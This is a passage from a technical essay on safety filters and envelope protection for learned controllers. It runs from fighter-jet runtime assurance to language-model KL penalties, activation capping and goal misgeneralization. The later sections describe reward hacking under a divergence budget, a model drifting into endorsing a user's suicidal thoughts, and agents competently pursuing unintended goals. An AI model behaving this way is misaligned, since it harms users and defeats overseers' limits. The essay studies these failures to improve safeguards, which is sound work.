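where h is the margin to the nearest limit, and h_b is positive if the aircraft has by then reached a condition it can hold indefinitely. A state is safe if h_I is not negative. The computer tests only the current state, so it never has to map the whole safe set.

Their backup is a level 180° turn, which takes the aircraft away from a forbidden area without changing its altitude. The radius of the turn is

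R = V²/(g tan φ)

where φ is the bank angle. At 200 metres per second and 60° of bank, the radius is about 2.4 km. An aircraft flying straight at a boundary 2 km away is therefore already outside the safe set. At 75° of bank the radius shrinks to 1.1 km, but the turn then requires nearly 3.9 g. A more aggressive backup enlarges the safe set but takes the aircraft closer to its other limits.

### Why the backup must work at the handover

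The monitor tests the state that the proposed action would lead to, not the current one. If that state passes, the backup will still be available if the monitor needs it at the next check. A governor's last command stays valid by the same induction.

The induction fails if the backup controller cannot fly the aircraft from the state in which it takes over. Singletary and colleagues' backup turn assumes a bank angle below 90°. A learned controller might roll the aircraft upside down, and the prediction would then start from a state that the manoeuvre was not designed for. Their model also treats the angle of attack as zero, so it cannot predict whether the turn would stall the wing.

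If the backup is a person, the safe set has to allow for reaction time. If a pilot needs three seconds to take over, an aircraft flying at 200 metres per second travels 600 metres in that time.

A backup controller usually abandons the task, so a monitor that switches to it too readily makes the learned controller useless. In *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020) tried to balance safety against completing the task by using reinforcement learning to learn the switching rule. In reinforcement learning, software tries many actions and adjusts itself to collect more of a numerical reward. A learned rule may reduce unnecessary switches, but it makes safety depend on a learned component again, which runtime assurance was meant to avoid.

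### Learned agents in a real fighter

Most of the flight evidence comes from the X-62A, a two-seat research aircraft at Edwards Air Force Base in California. According to The Air Current, the aircraft's system of "safety trips" dates from the late 1990s and monitors over 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, recalls that after a trip things still seem to get worse before slowly improving.

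The US defence research agency DARPA began flying learned agents on the X-62A in December 2022. The software came from EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (DARPA, 2023). In the same announcement, quoted in The Aviationist's *Artificial Intelligence Successfully Piloted The X-62 VISTA* (2023), the programme manager reported no major issues but some differences from the simulations. Defense One (2024) reports 21 test flights up to September 2023, when an agent fought a mock dogfight against a human pilot in another F-16. Two pilots were on board the X-62A. The programme manager said the purpose of the dogfight was to show a way to test such agents safely.

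Edwards Air Force Base reports that the pilots never had to use their safety switch during the dogfights. That switch is separate from the automatic trips, so the agents may still have exceeded some of the 200 limits. According to a DARPA video cited by Breaking Defense (2024), the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight. However, the team had also written safety algorithms for the agent, so it is hard to tell how much of the good record is due to the learned part. Aerospace America reports that in another series of flights, in which agents had to dodge a simulated missile, the crew took over whenever an agent exceeded its safety parameters.

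The trips also made development faster. The Air Force Research Laboratory says its team can fly an agent, update it with the flight data and fly the new version within hours. Each update changes the controller, and with it the region where the controller has been validated, so a team that had to validate every version from scratch could not work this fast. The argument for relying on the trips holds for any network, provided that they can recover the aircraft from whatever state the network has put it in.

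Agents have since taken on harder tasks. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that in April 2026 they used live data from an infrared sensor to fly 27 intercepts of airborne targets in eight flights. *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler) describes a parallel programme that tested rules to stop an agent from violating limits set by its users. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an agent was flying a converted standard F-16 under human supervision. The X-62A's safety record does not automatically carry over to that aircraft, because it depends partly on the X-62A's own safety trips.

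### A filter that shares control

A safety trip takes all control away at once. Singletary and colleagues wanted a gentler transition, so their system mixes two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

with λ = e^(−βh_I) inside the safe set. Far from any limit λ is close to 0, and at the edge of the safe set it is 1. Suppose h_I is measured in seconds to a boundary and β is 0.5. The backup then contributes less than 1% of the command at ten seconds, 37% at two seconds and all of it at zero.

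They tested the system on the X-62A in September 2024, with 14 test points over five flights. A human pilot, rather than a learned agent, flew the aircraft and deliberately tried to break the limits. The system kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet and out of a forbidden area, even when the pilot rolled hard towards it. The load factor exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g, because the system only capped the command and the real aircraft's response was more complicated than the model's.

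When the pilot kept pushing towards an altitude limit, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control shifted back and forth between pilot and backup. The researchers could have reduced this by giving the backup more control, but they wanted the pilot to keep some. The aircraft also lost speed rapidly in some tests, even though the filter enforced the limits it was given. An airliner's envelope protection is designed to handle this danger, and the researchers suggest adding limits on angle of attack and pitch.

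A pilot who deliberately tries to exceed the limits is a demanding test, but a neural network may fail in ways a person would not. The 2024 simulation of the X-62A tested a runtime assurance system with a network trained by reinforcement learning. That network only had to hold a given altitude, heading and speed, so the simulation provides little evidence about an agent trained to dogfight.

### Training with the filter switched on

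A controller trained without its safety filter may work badly with it. This can cause chattering, in which the system jerks back and forth because the controller keeps proposing an unsafe action and the filter keeps blocking it.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, compared ways of including the filter in training. They started in simulation, with a small quadrotor drone that had to fly a figure of eight. The permitted area was 5% smaller than the figure, so the drone could not follow the path exactly without breaking a limit. The filter predicted the drone's motion 20 steps ahead and changed an action as little as possible to keep the drone safe.

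The researchers made three changes to ordinary training. They filtered every action, started each practice flight from a state that the filter could keep safe, and subtracted a penalty from the reward:

α × ‖proposed action − filtered action‖²

With all three changes, 0.22% of training steps broke a limit, compared with 82.8% in ordinary training. The remaining violations occurred because the researchers had allowed the filter to exceed the limits slightly when it found no other solution. In the final tests, the filter was on for every controller. Controllers trained with the filter scored up to 7.3% higher than those from ordinary training, and their commands changed up to 75% less abruptly.

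A simpler method, penalising broken limits in ordinary training, closed much of the gap and cut the filter's advantage in score to 2.0%. On a real drone the advantage was at most 1.5%, and the controllers trained with the filter gave slightly jerkier commands. The filter's larger benefit was safety during training, which matters most when training on real hardware. Filtering also reduced the practice needed, although each simulated step took up to five times as long to compute.

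When the researchers removed the filter, every controller broke limits, including those trained with it. A controller trained with a filter can become dependent on it, much as critics say pilots become dependent on envelope protection. If a sensor fault switches the filter off, the controller may exceed a limit.

### Does a filter limit final performance?

Oh and colleagues (2026) prove that blocking actions need not reduce what a controller can eventually achieve, although many researchers assume it must. Their theorem concerns a perfect filter, which changes an action only if that action could take the system out of the largest safe set.

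Whatever the network outputs, the filtered behaviour is safe, so it cannot earn more reward than the best safe controller. A perfect filter leaves the best safe controller's actions unchanged, so the network can still learn to behave like that controller. The highest reward achievable with the filter therefore equals the best safe controller's reward. If training with the filter brings the network within some small distance ε of that maximum, the network and filter together come within ε of the best safe controller's reward.

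The proof assumes that every practice run starts in the safe set, that the system and its rewards do not change over time (ice on a wing would violate this), and that the learning algorithm converges. It also requires a perfect filter, which is the hardest condition to meet. With the 60° backup turn, an aircraft flying straight at a boundary has to turn away at least 2.4 km before it, while with the 75° turn it can wait until little more than 1.1 km. If the task requires flying straight at the boundary between those distances, the 60° backup prevents training from ever finding the best safe controller.

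Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car with two tasks, one of which was to drive fast around a circle without crossing a surrounding wall. They trained a fallback controller and a network that estimated whether each state was safe. One filter relied on the network's estimate and allowed some violations. The other simulated the fallback before accepting each action and allowed no violations in five training runs per task. Controllers trained with either filter scored at least as well as those trained without one.

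This second filter was reliable because a stopped car is safe. If the fallback could stop the car without hitting anything, no further proof was needed. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its designers have to find another condition it can hold indefinitely, such as a level turn in empty airspace, and show that the aircraft can always reach it.

Both studies support training a controller with the filter it will later use. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues got their best scores with a moderate penalty for corrections by the filter. The theorem shows that no penalty is necessary if the filter is perfect and training continues long enough. The results do not conflict, because Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used an approximate filter and finite training.

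The penalty also discourages chattering, which the theorem doesn't cover unless the reward includes it. A network could propose a wild action at every step, have the filter correct it each time, and still be optimal under the theorem. The penalty seems worth keeping for an aircraft with passengers or actuators that wear out.

### When the protection itself is learned

Engineers can also use a learned system to limit a pilot or a conventional controller. Catak, Altunkaya and colleagues (2024), in *Enhanced Flight Envelope Protection*, trained a small network to protect a simulated F-16. The network took seven inputs, including angle of attack, load factor and roll rate, and could add a correcting pitch rate to the pilot's command. The reward fell as the angle of attack rose above 90% of its limit, or when the load factor or pitch rate exceeded its own limit.

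The researchers compared the learned protection with a classical one, which gradually reduces the pilot's command near a limit. Both kept the aircraft within its limits during a strong steady pull and a steady push. In a third test, the aircraft rolled at 60° per second while the command changed from nose-up to nose-down, and only the learned protection kept it within its limits. The result is promising, but the researchers designed both protections, and a classical one tuned by an aircraft manufacturer might have done better.

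They then tried pitch commands from −10° to 25° per second in steps of half a degree. Without roll, the learned protection passed every test, although the strongest nose-down command briefly took the aircraft past a limit. The researchers counted a failure only after two seconds beyond the limit, which is lenient because a wing can stall in less time. When they added a roll command, the aircraft's angle of attack, load factor and pitch rate oscillated, and two runs failed.

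A penalty in training only discourages violations, whereas a filter with a valid safe set prevents them. Lavanakul, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Filters for Black-Box Dynamical Systems by Learning Discriminating Hyperplanes*, bring learning closer to the filter's form. For each state x, their network produces numbers a and b that divide the possible actions u into two groups, and the filter picks the action nearest to the proposed one that satisfies

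a(x)ᵀu ≥ b(x)

One way to train the filter network is to label actions by whether they take the system out of a known safe set. The training penalises accepting an unsafe action more heavily than rejecting a safe one. Engineers can reuse the trained filter for new tasks because it does not depend on the controller's task. But it protects the system only if it classifies actions correctly, including in states that were not sampled for training.

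The car experiments suggest that it is better to simulate a learned fallback before relying on it, as the filter with no violations did. A mistake by the network could then make the filter too cautious, but could not make it accept an unsafe action as long as the simulation was accurate.

### Safe but unfamiliar

Catak and colleagues trace the oscillation in their F-16 to the network's training. The network received the roll rate and bank angle as inputs, but the training flights never included a roll command, so it learned to give them little weight. An F-16 that begins to roll in level flight is in a safe state, but the network had not been trained on that state.

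The same problem has appeared in real aircraft. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (Emami, Castaldi and colleagues, 2026) describes NASA tests between 2006 and 2008 of a modified F-15 with a neural network that adapted in flight. The network improved pitch control after simulated structural damage. Results were mixed with control surface faults, and the inputs of the pilot and the control system sometimes combined to make the aircraft oscillate in roll. After the project, one of NASA's main concerns was unpredictable behaviour in unexpected conditions.

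Engineers derive a safe set from the aircraft's limits, not from the network's training, so it does not contain this information. They can separately define the conditions in which a system should work, as its *operational design domain*. Oh and colleagues describe this as the conditions under which a specified class of failures should never occur. For a network that lands an aircraft, the domain might be daylight, a dry runway and crosswinds of up to 20 knots.

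Suppose the crosswind rises to 40 knots during an approach. Speed, angle of attack and bank are within their limits, and the backup, a climb away from the runway, would still work. The filter therefore passes on every command unchanged, even though the network was never trained in such a wind and may let the aircraft drift sideways at touchdown. A limit on sideways drift would catch this mistake, but engineers can write limits only for mistakes they have thought of.

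## Can staying on-distribution itself be made a limit?

Engineers could limit how far the system strays from the network's training data, instead of trying to foresee every mistake. A filter that measures this distance could steer away from unfamiliar situations in general, including the 40-knot crosswind.

Familiarity then takes the place of angle of attack as the limited quantity. One measure of it is the data density P(s, a), which is high where the training data contain many examples of action a in state s. Researchers usually work with its negative logarithm,

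E(s, a) = −ln P(s, a)

which rises as a situation becomes rarer. A situation counts as familiar if its density is at least some threshold c, or equivalently if E is at most −ln c.

### Familiar now, unfamiliar later

A limit on density alone has the same flaw as clipping, because a system can be in a state that is common in its training data but from which every path leads to a rare one. Suppose a drone's training data cover three states: it is over open country in 60% of the data, flying up a narrow valley in 39%, and at the valley's closed end in 1%. The valley is common in the data because most recordings stopped partway up it. From open country, the drone can stay where it is or enter the valley. The valley is too narrow to turn round in, so the drone then has to fly on to the end, where it can only circle.

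| State | Share of data | E | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open country | 60% | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Valley | 39% | 0.94 | 4.61 |
| Closed end | 1% | 4.61 | 4.61 |

With a threshold of 10%, E may not exceed 2.30. A density limit therefore lets the drone into the valley, where E is 0.94, but one step later the drone has no permitted move.

Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, solve this with the function G in the last column. It gives the least familiar situation that the system will have to pass through, even if it avoids unfamiliar situations as well as it can:

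G(s, a) = max{E(s, a), min over a′ of G(s′, a′)}

Here s′ is the next state and a′ the next action. The computer starts with G = E and applies the formula until the values stop changing. The example leaves out the actions, so it has one value per state. On the first pass, the valley's value becomes 4.61, the same as the closed end's, because the closed end is the only state that can follow the valley. Open country stays at 0.51 because the drone can remain there. A limit of 2.30 on G therefore keeps the drone out of the valley.

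A governor's admissible set rests on the same reasoning, since it contains only combinations from which the constraints can hold forever. The proof is also similar. By the formula, G is at least the value of the best next move, so a system below the limit always has a move that keeps it below. G is also at least E, so every state on that path is familiar. The fallback differs, because a governor holds its last command, while here the system may need a series of different actions.

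Planning further ahead with an ordinary density limit does not solve the problem. Kang and colleagues construct, for any planning horizon, a data set in which the dead end lies just beyond that horizon. Planners that use learned models often look only 10 or 20 steps ahead.

The proof needs an exact G, and a learned one has errors. Training may also use a discount factor γ slightly below 1, which gives the distant future less weight. Even with no other errors, the guaranteed density then falls from c to c^(1/γᵗ) after t steps. With c = 1% and γ = 0.99, the guaranteed density after 100 steps is about 3 in a million.

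Kang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated hopping robot, a lunar lander and the control of a patient's blood sugar. A planner with a learned model of each system earned more reward under a limit on G than under a plain density limit, a limit on disagreement between several models, or no limit. The threshold mattered a great deal. With a loose one the hopper fell over, with a moderate one it reached its target, and with a strict one it stayed in familiar states by standing still.

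### Learning the limit from camera images

A camera image contains thousands of numbers, so researchers first train a network to compress it into a short list called a latent state. Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, learn a barrier function on this latent state that is positive for states seen in the demonstrations and negative elsewhere. They had only safe demonstrations, so they made negative examples by picking actions the demonstrator was unlikely to take, predicting the state one step later and labelling that state unfamiliar. The finished filter corrects actions as an ordinary barrier filter does.

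In one simulation, a round robot had to cross a room with an obstacle in the middle, under a controller that headed straight for the goal. The filter cut the share of time the robot spent in collision or outside the room from 46.7% to 0.28%. In another, a car had to follow a corridor with four right-angle turns, under a controller that only drove straight ahead. The filter cut the car's time in collision from 81% to 1.56%. The best alternative, a plain density limit with a strict threshold, reached 2.48% and 8.78% in the two simulations, and it changed the controllers' commands about 1.7 and 2.7 times as much as the filter did.

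These results are good, but the tests suit the method because every demonstration was safe, which made staying near the demonstrations almost the same as staying safe. Castañeda and colleagues also point out that training enforces the barrier conditions only at sampled points, so the system is not guaranteed to stay in the familiar region.

The safety filter in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) uses a world model, a network that predicts how the latent state will change after each action. In one test, the world model's training data had no examples of a car entering a certain forbidden area. When used to predict what would happen there, the model wrongly showed the car jumping to a safe place outside. The predicted state looked familiar, so a check on that state alone would have missed the error.

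They therefore measure the uncertainty of the step and not the familiarity of its result. Several small networks predict the same next state, and their disagreement, after correction for ordinary noise, gives an uncertainty u. The filter's safety margin is

margin = min{margin to known failures, κ(ε − u)}

where κ is a positive constant and ε the largest acceptable uncertainty. The margin is negative if the system has reached a known failure or if the world model is too unsure. The researchers then train a fallback policy that keeps this margin positive for as long as possible.

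The first large test was a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. Over 1,000 starting positions, it failed 41% of the time with no filter, 30% with a filter that accounted only for known failures and 20% with the uncertainty-aware one. Timeouts rose from 1% to 8%. In the second test, which used a real arm and a Jenga tower, the researchers replayed 50 action sequences that had knocked the tower over. The replays still failed 82% of the time with the simpler filter and 8% with the uncertainty-aware one.

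Seo and colleagues used recordings kept out of training to set the threshold ε for the stack so that, with 95% probability, a new run of a familiar kind has at least 95% of its steps below it. This limits false alarms but not the number of unfamiliar steps the filter misses, and the researchers offer no guarantee for the system as a whole. If even the fallback looks too uncertain, an extended version stops the arm and asks for a person, but an aircraft in flight cannot stop and wait for help.

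### A flight envelope that nobody wrote down

ONERA, the French aerospace research agency, has applied this idea to an aircraft. *Reinforcement-learning-inspired Autonomous Flight Envelope Protection*, a paper by Antonakis and Kraïem for a May 2026 conference, describes a system meant to spare designers from finding and tuning each limit by hand. They trained a neural model of a simulated aerobatic aircraft on only 362 seconds of flight. Their protection works from the uncertainty in the model's parameters, which grows quickly where the data provide little information. It has no limit on angle of attack.

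Ten times a second, the software predicts the next four seconds of flight. If the uncertainty of the predictions exceeds ten times its average over the training data, the software applies a penalty that grows with the excess, and adjusts the aileron, elevator and rudder commands to reduce that penalty. The designers say the factor of ten is the only setting they need to choose, and they found that its exact value made little difference.

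The tests used four recorded sequences of pilot commands. The protection hardly intervened in the gentle one. In the other three, which combined hard movements of all the controls near the stall, the unprotected aircraft reached angles of attack of up to 50°. With the protection on, angle of attack and sideslip both stayed below 15°.

The software found a sensible boundary without anyone supplying it, but the boundary marks where the model predicts well, which is not necessarily where the aircraft flies well. The training flights included deliberate stalls, with angles of attack above 100°, and the model was presumably uncertain there because it had few examples of very erratic motion. With many more recordings of stalls, the uncertainty might shrink and the protection might allow the aircraft to stall.

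Antonakis and Kraïem present the study as a feasibility demonstration. The penalty discourages high uncertainty without forbidding it, all the tests were in simulation, and the paper contains no formal proof of stability. A certified protection also has to pass far more manoeuvres than the four sequences tested.

### Where familiarity misleads

A density estimate is itself a learned model, and it has the least training data in the sparse regions where the filter most depends on it. Seo and colleagues compared several measures on a simulated car whose true safe set they could calculate. Disagreement between models classified states as safe or unsafe with 94% accuracy, averaged over the two classes. A density estimate based on the latent state alone reached 77%. Including the action raised this to 92%, so much of the shortfall came from ignoring what the car was about to do.

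More data can make a familiarity limit unnecessary. In another test with the same car, the training data combined 1,000 expert drives with a varying number of random ones. With 50 random drives, the uncertainty-aware filter was right 93% of the time and the simpler filter 84%. With 500, both reached 97%. The limit helps most when engineers cannot collect data near the danger, as with a full stall in an airliner.

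A learned controller can handle a familiar situation badly. If a network learned to land from thousands of flights in which pilots cut the power too early, a hard landing is well within its training distribution, and a familiarity limit will let it repeat the mistake. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that a learned model can be inaccurate even where data are plentiful.

The opposite mistake is to treat every rare situation as dangerous. Seo and colleagues faced this problem in their car simulation. A car that had avoided the obstacle and driven off the edge of the mapped area was safe, but the world model had no data there. They used the car's true position to switch off the uncertainty penalty outside the map. A filter with only camera images would not have that position.

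In an emergency, the right action may be one with almost no recorded examples. When US Airways 1549 lost both engines, landing on a river saved everyone on board. Every path available was unusual, so a strict limit on G would have left no permitted action. A controller that instead chose the least unfamiliar path might have turned towards a runway, as in every landing it had practised, whether or not it could reach one.

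### What ten nats allow

Developers of language models use a familiarity limit of their own. They first train a model to predict text and then often use reinforcement learning to make its replies score higher on some reward. To stop it from drifting too far, they subtract a penalty for diverging from a base model, usually the same model before reinforcement learning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard objective, which is to maximise the average of

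r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_base)

where x is the prompt, y the reply, r the reward, π the new model and β the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π(y|x)/π_base(y|x)) over the new model's replies. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

The penalty has a purpose similar to that of envelope protection. The reward usually comes from another learned model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains that the penalty keeps the new model near the region where that reward model was trained. Outside that region, the new model may find replies that score well only because the reward model is wrong.

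As a limit, though, the divergence is looser than it looks. Suppose the base model produces some outcome, such as code with a hidden flaw, with probability p. A new model that always produces this outcome, but otherwise varies its replies as the base model would, has a divergence of ln(1/p). A budget of 10 nats therefore permits any outcome with

p ≥ e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.000045

to become certain. The base model would have produced it about once in 22,000 replies. Spread over a reply of 500 tokens (the word fragments that the model writes one at a time), 10 nats is only 0.02 per token.

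Because the divergence is an average, the same limit also allows rarer outcomes if they happen less often. For example, an outcome with a base probability of one in two billion can come to happen half the time. The usual penalty does not set a fixed limit, since a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for any finite divergence. It completely rules out only replies to which the base model gives zero probability, and language models give almost every reply some probability.

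The penalty and G also measure different kinds of familiarity. Kang and colleagues use the density of state and action together, so an unfamiliar state counts against the limit whatever the system does next. The divergence compares only the replies to a given prompt, so it doesn't penalize the prompt itself for being unfamiliar.

Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the penalty is weakest here. A base model that learned by imitating trusted people cannot rule out much in a situation it has never seen, so it gives some probability to actions those people would never take. Reinforcement learning can then make these actions more likely while incurring only a small penalty. In the extreme case, the trusted people never take an action, the base model takes it occasionally, and the new model copies the base model exactly. The new model's divergence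 from the people is then infinite, even though its divergence from the base model is zero.

Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of what it has seen and gives simpler ones more weight. After a simple event that has never happened before, some policy can earn nearly the maximum reward while staying close to the imitator. The bound on how far this policy diverges from the imitator depends on the length of the program needed to describe the reward, the event and the target value, but not directly on the amount of training data. As the data grows, the simplest events that have not yet happened become more complex, but extremely slowly.

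Real language models are not ideal imitators, and Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that systems were too weak to show the full failure. But they trained a version of the open model Mixtral with reinforcement learning and found that it exploited the base model's tendency to give simple behaviour some probability. As a remedy, they propose a base model that asks for help when it is uncertain, but they had no practical version to test.

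How much damage the penalty prevents also depends on the errors in the reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if extreme errors are common enough, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward under the penalty while being no more useful than the base model. The reward models they measured did not appear to have such errors. If extreme errors are rare, then in theory loosening the penalty can make the model more useful.

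According to *CARE-RFT* (2026), the penalty helps keep a model's answers factual and its confidence accurate, but it reduces the gains from training on mathematical reasoning, because new ways of reasoning often begin with steps to which the base model assigns low probability. Some developers have dropped the penalty. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps it but periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the model being trained. Training can then continue to improve the model, but the penalty is measured from the latest copy, so the distance from the original model has no fixed limit.

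### Capping one internal number

Activation capping limits a number inside the model while it runs. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 characters and found a direction in these activations that separates the models' usual helpful assistant from other characters. A model's position along this direction shows roughly how assistant-like it is at that moment.

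Coding and writing tasks kept the models near the assistant end, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved them away from it. In one conversation, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it endorsed a simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

The cap changes a layer's activations h by the rule

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where v is the direction, ⟨h, v⟩ the position along it and τ the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the position is 3, the rule moves it up to 5 (taking v to have length 1). If the position is 7, nothing changes. Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of the positions in their recordings, which is about where the ordinary assistant sits, and applied the cap to 8 of the 64 layers in one model and 16 of the 80 in another.

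On 1,100 prompts designed to draw a model into a harmful role, the cap reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% with no overall loss on four tests of ability. Without the cap, the prompts worked between 65% and 88% of the time, depending on the model, so a 60% cut would still leave about a quarter to a third of them working. In the suicide conversation, the capped model recognised that the user was in distress.

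The cap is a form of clipping, which failed for the sliding object because the object had momentum. Not looking ahead may matter less here, since the researchers found that a model's position depends mainly on the user's latest message and much less on its previous position. A conversation can still become harmful over many turns as the user's beliefs change, because the cap does not track those beliefs.

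A more serious weakness is that the position is only a rough sign of harm, so a hard limit on it would not strictly limit behaviour. Its correlation with harmful replies was moderate, between 0.39 and 0.52. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant, though only the demon often gave harmful replies.

The cap also needs recalibrating when conditions change, much as Airbus's angle-of-attack limits vary with Mach number. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that caps set from English conversations do not transfer to other languages. Lu and colleagues did not test models trained to reason at length or the strongest models of the time.

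### A guardrail that looks ahead

Most guardrails for language models classify a request or a reply and block it if it looks harmful. Blocking may not be safe when the model is acting in the world. If a model is steering a car towards an obstacle, refusing to answer will cause a crash.

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, give such agents a safety filter of the kind that engineers use for robots. They define a margin to failure, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the money left in a shopping budget. They then train a small language model to estimate

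V = the largest possible value of (the smallest future margin)

If V is negative at a state, no series of actions from there can avoid failure. The trained model replaces any action that would lead to such a state. Like G, V describes the worst point on the best available path, but it measures distance to failure rather than familiarity.

When the trained guardrail drove the whole way itself in a simulated driving task, it reached the goal 77.3% of the time and failed 18.8% of the time. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning and no special training for the task, succeeded 39.5% of the time. In a shopping task, each model could remove at most five items to bring a cart under $50. The guardrail succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, as did the much larger GPT-4o, so special training added little there.

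The guardrail could also advise a driver, played by another language model. It raised the driver's success rate from 44.9% to 64.2%, but it had to intervene at 62% of time steps.

The researchers also tried a monitor that predicted only whether the next action would cause a crash. Pairing it with a good recovery policy hardly improved the success rate, because the monitor often raised the alarm after the crash had become unavoidable.

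Their own monitor overestimated its ability to recover. It detected only 56% of the cases in which its fallback would have failed.

The methods in this section differ in whether they set a hard limit, look ahead and come with a proof:

| Method | Hard limit? | Looks ahead? | What researchers have proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov density model | Yes, with an exact G | Yes, indefinitely | The system can stay familiar, with an exact G |
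| In-distribution barrier function | Meant to be, but learned | Yes, through the barrier | Nothing about the learned filter |
| Uncertainty-aware filter | Meant to be, but learned | Yes | A bound on false alarms |
| ONERA's protection | No, a penalty | Four seconds | Nothing about stability |
| Divergence penalty | No, a penalty | Only in training | Limits on what it can prevent |
| Activation capping | Yes, on an internal number | No | Only that the number stays above the cap |
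| Guardrail for language-model agents | Meant to be, but learned | Yes | Safety with an exact V |

Developers can't compute an exact G or V for a language model, so they have to measure how often a learned one is wrong. Pandya and colleagues could do this because their simulator showed which cars crashed, but they name the need for such simulators as a main limitation. A shopping budget is easy to simulate, but nobody has a reliable simulator for what a distressed person will do after a month of conversations.

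## Would an envelope stop a system that pursues the wrong goal?

A filter or a governor can keep a controller in the conditions where it works, but it may not stop one that pursues the wrong goal. Such a controller can work perfectly without ever issuing a command that exceeds the limits.

### Skilled at the wrong task

The standard demonstration of this uses the video game CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. When they then put the coin in random places, the trained agents still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end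 of the level.

This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. If the agent had died or got stuck, that would have been a capability failure, the kind that envelope protection guards against.

To make the distinction precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a run τ, the sequence of states and actions that the agent goes through. One probability, p_agent(τ), assumes that the agent is pursuing some reward, and averages over many possible rewards. The other, p_device(τ), assumes that it follows some rule with no aim. An agent has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little reward in the new conditions and, on average,

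p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

If an agent reaches the right-hand end of a hundred different levels, past different obstacles each time, its behavior is much easier to explain as an attempt to get there than as aimless movement.

The success rate alone can hide the problem, because the agent often bumps into the coin on its way. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive.

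Training could not have corrected the agent, because running right and fetching the coin earned the same reward in every training level. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the general result as a lemma. If two goals both fit the training situations but differ elsewhere, training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one. Langosco and colleagues expect this to happen mainly when the unintended goal is easier to learn.

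A little variety in the training levels can help agents learn the intended goal. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in 2% of the levels, the agents learned to go for it much more reliably. If an agent that ignores the coin still hits it in about half of those levels, it loses only 1% of the total reward, so a difference of about that size was enough to change what the agents learned.

A safety filter that blocked any move into an enemy or a pit would have allowed nearly all of the agent's moves, because the agent was already good at avoiding both. When the filter intervened, it would have helped the agent reach the wrong end of the level.

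A familiarity limit looks more promising, since the agent had never seen a coin in the middle of a level. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations, which consistently improved the results. But the methods that relied on the agent's internal state asked only after the agent had made a mistake, apparently because that state did not represent the coin. A monitor that examined the raw image might do better, but it would also react to many harmless novelties.

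### Germanwings 9525

On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings flight 9525 left the cockpit while the A320 was cruising at 38,000 feet from Barcelona to Düsseldorf with 150 people on board. About half a minute later, the co-pilot changed the autopilot's target altitude to 100 feet, the lowest value it accepts. Ten minutes after that, the aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing everyone on board. BEA's *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016) concludes that the co-pilot, who had a mental disorder with psychotic symptoms, acted deliberately.

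In control terms, he changed the reference and the autopilot followed it accurately. The aircraft descended at an average of about 3,500 feet per minute, on a path roughly 5° below the horizon and with a load factor close to 1 g. Its speed settled at about 345 knots, just below the maximum operating speed of 350. Angle of attack, load factor, pitch, bank and speed all stayed within their limits, so the protections did not intervene. The recorders showed no fault that could have contributed to the accident. The ground proximity warning system sounded for the last 25 seconds, but it could not change the aircraft's path.

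Nor was the co-pilot short of skill. His instructors and examiners had judged him above standard.

BEA similarly distinguishes between losing competence and misusing it. Aviation medicine sets the acceptable risk of pilot incapacitation by assuming that a second pilot can take over, an approach known as the "1% rule". That assumption works when a pilot faints, but it can fail when a pilot deliberately endangers the aircraft. BEA therefore argues that the target for missing a disorder that could lead a pilot to do this should be 0.01% or lower, at least a hundred times stricter, though it doubts that more thorough psychiatric checks could meet that target.

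### Limits on outcomes

A defender of envelopes can reply that the A320 had the wrong limits. Most of its protections are *competence limits*, which keep the aircraft where its controls work. Engineers can also set *outcome limits*, which prevent particular results whatever the pilot or controller is trying to do. One example is terrain clearance, which automatic ground collision avoidance already enforces on the F-16.

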